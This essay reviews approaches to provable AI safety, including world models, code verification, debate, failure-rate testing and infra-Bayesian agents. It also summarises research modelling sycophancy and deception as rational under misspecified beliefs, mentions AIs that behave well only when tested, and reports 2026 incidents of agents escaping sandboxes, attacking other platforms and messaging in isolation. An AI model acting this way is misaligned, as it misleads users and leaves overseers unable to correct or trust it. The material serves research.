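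Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest that the world model should instead list possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier should check the specification against all of them. Like a credal set, this approach leaves some probabilities unspecified, and they cite Kosoy's work as one source for the mathematics.

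For example, suppose the household robot moves at half a metre per second and can stop within half a second. The world model assumes only that nobody indoors moves faster than three metres per second. In half a second, the gap between the robot and a person shrinks by at most 1.75 metres. If the robot detects everyone who comes within two metres and brakes whenever it detects someone, it will always stop before contact. The proof covers toddlers, guests and burglars without predicting what they will do, but it doesn't cover the dog, which can run five metres in half a second.

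One objection to this approach is that the world may be too complex to model adequately, even in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that the guarantee will then be weaker where the model is less reliable. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe according to the model is safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand, this bound is only 37% after a thousand steps. The designers also have to get $\varepsilon$ from outside the model, because it describes how often the model fails in the real world.

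They also argue that an AI could pose a serious danger to humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require accurate models of the world. If such an AI is possible, so are the models. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the world is simply unpredictable. But people might not be able to check the AI's model. Causing harm also often takes less knowledge than preventing it. For example, an arsonist can start a fire without knowing where it will spread, which firefighters need to know to contain it.

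Finally, they reply that the objection applies to every safety strategy, because each relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, and Kosoy expects the same benefit from proofs in general. But some strategies rely on much weaker beliefs than others, and one that needed hardly any would be the best evidence against P4.

### Proofs about code

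A proof that a program never sends the wheels a command above half a metre per second would be such a case. It would hold in every house, with or without a dog, because it concerns only the program's inputs and outputs. Engineers already write specifications of this general kind for medical devices, drones and other controllers. Undecidability theorems don't rule out proving that a particular program meets its specification.

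The proof assumes that the hardware executes the program correctly and that the program affects the world only through the outputs the proof covers. These assumptions are still a model of part of the world, but the model is small, and people designed the part it describes. The model can still be wrong, as in Byrnes's example of the AI that turns its memory chips into a radio transmitter.

Verifying code can establish that a system obeys a speed limit, or that every message passes through a monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, people can verify only how outputs depend on inputs, although they usually care about outcomes. A chatbot's advice to take two tablets may help one person and kill another, depending on facts about the person that are not part of the program.

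### Debate before a judge

Another way to avoid writing a world model is to have AIs argue in front of a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. It draws on *interactive proofs*, a part of complexity theory that studies how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with far more.

Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of a million receipts, and the judge has time to read only one. Each AI states its total for the first half. If those totals differ, the AIs repeat this step on the first half. Otherwise they must disagree about the second half, so they repeat it there. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single receipt, and the judge reads it. An AI that lied about the total will lose to an honest opponent.

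Nayebi (2026) notes in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that debate depends critically on a correct and unbiased human judge who can verify claims exactly. In the example, the judge has to read the last receipt correctly, and the receipt has to be genuine. Many safety questions aren't so easy to check. A debate about whether a robot's plan is safe might depend on whether the family has a dog, and someone would have to go and look. The guarantee also assumes that at least one of the AIs plays well enough to expose a lie, and training may not produce such an AI.

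If all this holds, the judge gets correct answers to her questions. That would be extremely useful, but it is not alignment unless she asks the right questions and acts on the answers. Nayebi's own theorems show how expensive it can be to settle what people want. In the worst case, for $N$ people and AI systems to agree approximately on $M$ objectives, they must exchange a number of bits that grows at least like

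$$M N^2\log(1/\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement they are prepared to tolerate. Doubling the number of participants quadruples the cost, and unlimited computing power doesn't help. For one broad class of protocols, in which participants who start with different priors first establish a common one, the lower bound also grows in proportion to the number of states of the world that matter to each objective. So people can avoid writing a world model and still pay for the size of the world when they decide what they want. Nayebi concludes that they should agree on a short list of values instead of trying to encode all of them. These are worst-case bounds, and people who already agree about most things might need far less.

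### Counting failures

Testing provides the simplest guarantee that avoids modelling the world. Suppose the manufacturer places its robot in 3,000 randomly selected homes for a month, and it hurts nobody. If more than one home in a thousand would have had an accident, the chance of a clean record in all 3,000 would have been below 5%. The manufacturer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand similar homes would have an accident in a month. It doesn't need a model of dogs to get this guarantee, even though some of the homes have them.

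He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that bounds on failure rates are a more realistic aim than proofs that cover every scenario. Let $x$ be a scenario, drawn from the distribution $P$ that the system will encounter in use, and let $f(x)$ be 1 if the system fails in it and 0 otherwise. The aim is to prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[f(x)]<\theta$$

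for some threshold $\theta$ that society accepts. For robots that handle objects, they cite a threshold of one failure in 10,000 items. If the items are independent and there are no failures, about 30,000 of them are enough for 95% confidence. For aircraft, the threshold is one failure in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without one.

Simulation is much faster, but He and colleagues warn that it can underestimate the risk if the simulated scenarios don't match the real ones well. They distinguish conditions that hardly depend on the system, such as the weather, from those that respond to it, such as people trying to defeat its safety measures. For conditions that respond to the system, they suggest assuming a reasonable worst case. This again involves a set of possibilities without probabilities, so even a statistical approach may need something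 like set-valued hypotheses when the world reacts to the system.

Real-world testing doesn't avoid this problem either, because it covers only the conditions present during the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a perfect record over a million miles. Once human drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the record may no longer be a good guide to the cars' safety. An advanced AI might also recognize when people are testing it and behave well only then.

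A proven accident rate could be a sufficient safety guarantee for a laundry robot. P4 is much more plausible for the kind of AI Kosoy has in mind, which would have to protect humanity from other AIs. Its most important decisions would come up once, in circumstances that its earlier actions had helped create, and nobody could randomly sample those circumstances in advance.

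## Experiments with small agents and language models

P3 concerns how often agents fail because all their models are false. This is much harder to find out than a robot's accident rate, which its manufacturer can measure in a few thousand homes. The insured ship example shows only that such failures are possible. The few experiments so far use either agents simple enough that their hypotheses can be listed or language models, whose hypotheses nobody can read.

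### An infra-Bayesian agent in code

For years infra-Bayesianism was almost entirely mathematics. In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent that runs, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It handles only problems without states, such as bandits. The program represents each hypothesis, which is a set of a-measures, by a short list of the set's corners, because the worst case always occurs at a corner.

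With only one entry in the list, the agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian agent. It did so in four two-armed bandits, making every choice the same as a Bayesian agent run with the same random seeds. This checks the code but does not test whether the theory is useful.

The next test better matches the situation that motivates set-valued hypotheses. Before every pull, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism picks a new probability of paying 1 for each arm. The agent is given only the ranges of these probabilities, which are 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It loses at most 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm, when arm 1 is at 0.7 and arm 2 is at 0.4. A Bayesian agent that is wrongly certain of those two values always pulls arm 1 and can lose 0.5 per pull, when arm 1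 is at 0.3 and arm 2 is at 0.8.

Few designers would give an agent such a prior. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the ranges would also pull arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn anything in this test either. If arm 1 yielded 0.7 per pull for a million pulls and arm 2 yielded 0.4, the agent would stay with arm 2. Aryal and colleagues call this correct, since a hostile mechanism could be using arm 1 as bait. But if the agent could see what both arms would have yielded, Hedge would earn almost as much as the better arm over the whole run, which is at least about 0.4 per pull in every allowed environment and about 0.7 in this one.

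### The trap bandit

In their main experiment, one of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. Each run takes place in either a safe or a risky world. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of 1,000. The agent can carry on afterwards, so this isn't a trap in the strict sense. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is the 0.7 arm, and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior for both.

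| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Bayesian with Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Bayesian with Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
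| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Bayesian with Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

These numbers fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. That arm then yields 0.7 minus an expected loss of 10, while the other yields 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret. In its median run, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the trapped arm once. The greedy Bayesian with the 1% prior seems to have kept pulling it until the first catastrophe, which proves that the world is risky. An agent that keeps pulling it until then has a 63% chance of a catastrophe within 100 pulls, close to the 65% in the table.

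Both agents had the true world among their hypotheses, so the difference between 9.6 and 609.6 isn't evidence about non-realizability. The Bayesian agent failed because its prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1% when their true share was 99%. With a prior of 99%, it did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent.

A much less accurate prior would also have made the agent cautious. If the agent knows which arm pays better and gives risky worlds probability $a$, it expects that arm to earn $0.7-10a$, so it prefers the other arm whenever $a$ is above 0.04. A designer who had no idea how common risky worlds were and put the chance at 50% would have built a cautious agent.

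In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 means that it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Choosing arms at random would have given a regret of about 20. The agent learns which arm has the higher reward but avoids it, because in the worst case that arm is the trap. It therefore never gathers evidence that the arm is safe, and its regret keeps growing by 0.4 per pull. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that regret remains linear.

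The same agent has hardly any regret by Appel and Kosoy's measure, because its hypothesis guarantees only 0.3 per pull and the agent earns that. Its designers could get it to pull the better arm by adding a hypothesis that the world is safe, but only if they gave that hypothesis more than 96% of the weight. The designer of the Bayesian agent also has to judge how much weight to give such a hypothesis.

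The experiment shows that caution is worthwhile when a catastrophe would be far worse than the losses from being cautious. Going by the medians, the infra-Bayesian agent and the greedy Bayesian with the 1% prior do about equally well if 6% of worlds are risky. The experiment doesn't show that a set-valued learner performs better than a Bayesian in a world that neither can model exactly.

### Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor

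Aryal and colleagues also tried a small version of Newcomb's problem, with \$1 in the transparent box and either \$10 or nothing in the other. The predictor reads the agent's policy, which is its probability $p$ of taking only the opaque box, and has accuracy $\alpha$. The agent's expected winnings are

$$10\,\big(p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\big)+(1-p).$$

Raising $p$ increases this if $\alpha$ is above 0.55 and reduces it if $\alpha$ is below 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent correctly took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it.

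An ordinary learner that compares the average winnings from each action could get this wrong even with a perfect predictor. Because the predictor responds to the probability and not the act, taking both boxes pays \$1 more than taking one at any given $p$. The learner gradually shifts to taking both and ends up with \$1 instead of \$10. Aryal and colleagues cite a proof that learners of this general kind can fail to reach the best policy.

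But their own agent doesn't have to learn here. The designers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it compared policies using the correct formula. Any agent given the same information and formula would choose correctly, whether or not it considered worst cases. The harder problem for a theory of embedded agents is explaining how an agent could discover from experience that its world contains a predictor.

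### Flattery as the best reply to a wrong model

Language models often agree with users who are wrong, a behavior called *sycophancy*. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that sycophancy, confident falsehoods and deception all persist because they are rational for an agent whose model of the world is wrong. They take the idea from the economists Esponda and Pouzo, who in 2016 extended Berk's result to learners whose actions affect which data they see.

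Let the agent choose each action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$. Write $\mu(\cdot\mid a)$ for the true distribution of outcomes after $a$, and $\nu_\theta(\cdot\mid a)$ for the distribution under hypothesis $\theta$. With enough data, the agent ends up believing the hypotheses that minimize

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,D\big(\mu(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,\nu_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

An action is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if an agent that always takes it will arrive at beliefs under which that action is best. The agent may be losing a great deal, but no hypothesis in its class fits its data better than those it already believes, so it has no reason to change. The broader notion of *Berk-Nash rationalizability* also covers sets of actions that justify each other, so it allows for agents that never settle on one action.

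In the model of sycophancy, an AI can agree with a mistaken user or be honest. People approve of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of honesty with probability $p_H$, and the AI wants approval. Its hypotheses have a single parameter: agreement wins approval with probability $\theta$, and honesty with probability $1-\theta$. The AI thus can't conceive of a world in which people usually approve of both. If it agrees a fraction $\pi_S$ of the time, the hypothesis that fits best is

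$$\theta^*=\pi_S\,p_S+(1-\pi_S)(1-p_H),$$

and it prefers to agree if $\theta^*$ is above 1/2.

| $p_S$ | $p_H$ | Best choice | What the AI does in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Honesty | Is honest |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Honesty | Settles on either, depending on its habits |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Honesty | Keeps switching, and agrees about a third of the time |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Agreement | Agrees |

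An AI with a correct model would be honest whenever $p_H$ exceeds $p_S$, which is true for half of all possible pairs of approval rates. An AI with the wrong model is certain to be honest only if $p_H$ is above 1/2 and $p_S$ is below 1/2, which is true for a quarter of the pairs.

The second row shows that exploration doesn't always help. If the AI agrees 90% of the time, $\theta^*$ is 0.56, so it believes that people approve of honesty 44% of the time, even though it has been honest many times and won approval in 80% of those cases. It still prefers to agree, because its single parameter has to fit both kinds of answer and most of its data come from agreeing. Unlike AIXI with a dogmatic prior, this AI has all the evidence it needs but can't represent what the evidence shows. As with the insured ship, the problem is easy to fix once someone sees it. An AI that estimated the two approval rates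 separately would soon be honest.

Xu and colleagues use the same mathematics for confident falsehoods, with fluency in place of agreement.

### Deception and the risks an agent can believe in

A separate model covers deception. In it, an AI that deceives people earns 10 if it goes undetected and loses 40 if it is caught, while honesty always earns 5. Deception is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 10%. The true chance is 30%, so deceiving loses 5 on average. The AI's hypotheses differ only in the chance they assign to being caught, and designers or training have limited those values to some range.

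If the AI can only believe that the risk of being caught is between 1% and 5%, it deceives forever. It gets caught 30% of the time, but concludes that the risk is 5%, the closest value it can believe in. If the range is 20% to 50%, every hypothesis favours honesty, so the AI is always honest. It would stay honest even if the true risk were 2%, when all its hypotheses would be false and deception would serve it better. A wrong model can therefore make an agent safer than a correct one would. This is consistent with P3, which claims only that an agent with a wrong model may do terribly.

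Between these cases, say with a range of 5% to 50%, honesty is the only equilibrium, but deception is still rationalizable. An AI that is always honest gets no data about the risk, so an optimistic belief could lead it to start deceiving. Xu and colleagues take this as a second way for deception to persist. The argument doesn't work for a Bayesian that remembers its past, because if it kept deceiving, it would learn that the risk is 30% and stop. The theorem they rely on implies that whatever a learner does in the long run must be rationalizable, but it doesn't imply that every rationalizable action can last.

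They conclude that designers should shape what an AI is able to believe instead of only adjusting its rewards. The 20% to 50% range is an example of this, similar to Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. The guarantee doesn't depend on the true risk, but designers must know how much the AI values each outcome and have a way to limit its beliefs. Limiting beliefs is simple for a model with one parameter but much harder for a large neural network.

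### What the language models add

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families, including small versions such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They varied the rewards and mapped the resulting behaviour. They report that the maps match their theory: safe behaviour is confined to a limited region, and behaviour changes suddenly at its edges. They also report that theories in which the AI has a correct model fail to predict this pattern.

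A sudden change is weak evidence by itself, because an agent with a correct model also switches abruptly when one option overtakes the other. The location of the changes distinguishes the two models, since a correct model puts the boundary where $p_S$ equals $p_H$ and the wrong model puts boundaries where either rate crosses 1/2. If language models follow the second pattern, they aren't simply choosing whatever earns the most approval.

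But this pattern has a simpler explanation. Suppose an agent has no model of the world and follows one rule, which is to keep doing what it has been doing if people usually approve, and otherwise switch. This agent is honest in the first row of the table, sticks to either habit in the second, keeps switching in the third and agrees in the fourth. It produces the same four regions, so a map of behaviour can't show that a language model has the one-parameter belief. Xu and colleagues assume that belief to derive their predictions, and describe it as one representative form of misspecification among many.

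Evidence about the AI's estimates would be more informative. Suppose an AI has mostly agreed with people and has seen them approve of 80% of its honest answers. If it has the wrong model, it should estimate that approval rate at about 44%. If it follows the simple rule, it needs no estimate and could report 80% if asked. Deception is similarly ambiguous. An AI that keeps deceiving when penalties rise may be unable to believe in the risk, may care little about the penalty, or may not be weighing costs and benefits at all.

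The tests are therefore consistent with the theory but don't support it much more than they support rival theories. They also cover choices between two options with immediate feedback, whereas Kosoy is mainly concerned with agents that make long plans in a world they can't simulate.

### Where realistic assumptions come from

People who build AI systems can have false models too, as several incidents in 2026 showed. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox that the company had trusted, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that agents meant to be isolated had also been exchanging messages. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests. A proof that these systems were harmless as long as the tests were sealed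 might have been valid, but it would have guaranteed nothing because the tests were not sealed. This supports P2 but is little evidence about P1 or P3, because the false assumptions belonged to the developers and not to the agents' hypothesis classes. Set-valued hypotheses would not necessarily have helped, since a set-valued model can also include the false assumption that the environment is sealed.

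An exchange in the comments on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a 2021 forum post, addressed whether learning theory can supply assumptions that are both true and useful. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had said in a talk that he didn't expect formal learning theory to be relevant. The post's author agreed about classical learning theory but thought infra-Bayesianism went beyond its limits.

Shah's main complaint was that theorists had not explained why neural networks generalize. A network that learns to read handwritten digits can also memorize the same pictures with random labels, but then it is useless on new ones. Since the network is the same in both cases, the explanation has to include an assumption about the world that produced the data. Theorists seemed reluctant to make one, and Shah didn't see an interesting one in infra-Bayesianism.

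The author replied that it does make one, namely that partial models can usefully describe the world even if no usable model describes it completely. Shah asked whether this wasn't true of every world. In a sense it is, because "anything can happen" is also a partial model. The author answered that the models must also be useful. A partial model is useful if an agent that relies on it can be sure of a worthwhile reward. In some possible universes, nobody could predict anything without modelling the smallest details. Ours has simple patterns at many scales, so people can predict a good deal from models far smaller than the world.

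Shah said he was "pretty convinced". He restated the assumption as the existence of a partial model good enough to give a non-vacuous regret bound, and called it reasonable. He still thought the existing work had not made much progress, though it might eventually help. The author did not claim that infra-Bayesian systems would compete with neural networks.

The author once took Shah to be arguing that realistic assumptions must come from experiment, not theory. Shah replied that he had been complaining only about attempts to explain generalization in neural networks, so neither of them defended the stronger view. That view is half right, since theorists can work out which assumptions would be enough for a guarantee, but only observation can show whether those assumptions hold in a particular household, hospital or computer network.

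The experiments with the infra-Bayesian agent don't settle this either, because its designers also built the test worlds and gave it hypotheses they knew to be true. A better test would use records of something nobody can model exactly, such as people moving around a building. The experimenters would fix a class of partial models in advance, let the agent learn from part of the records, and then check how many of its favoured models fit the remaining records and how much reward those models guaranteed.
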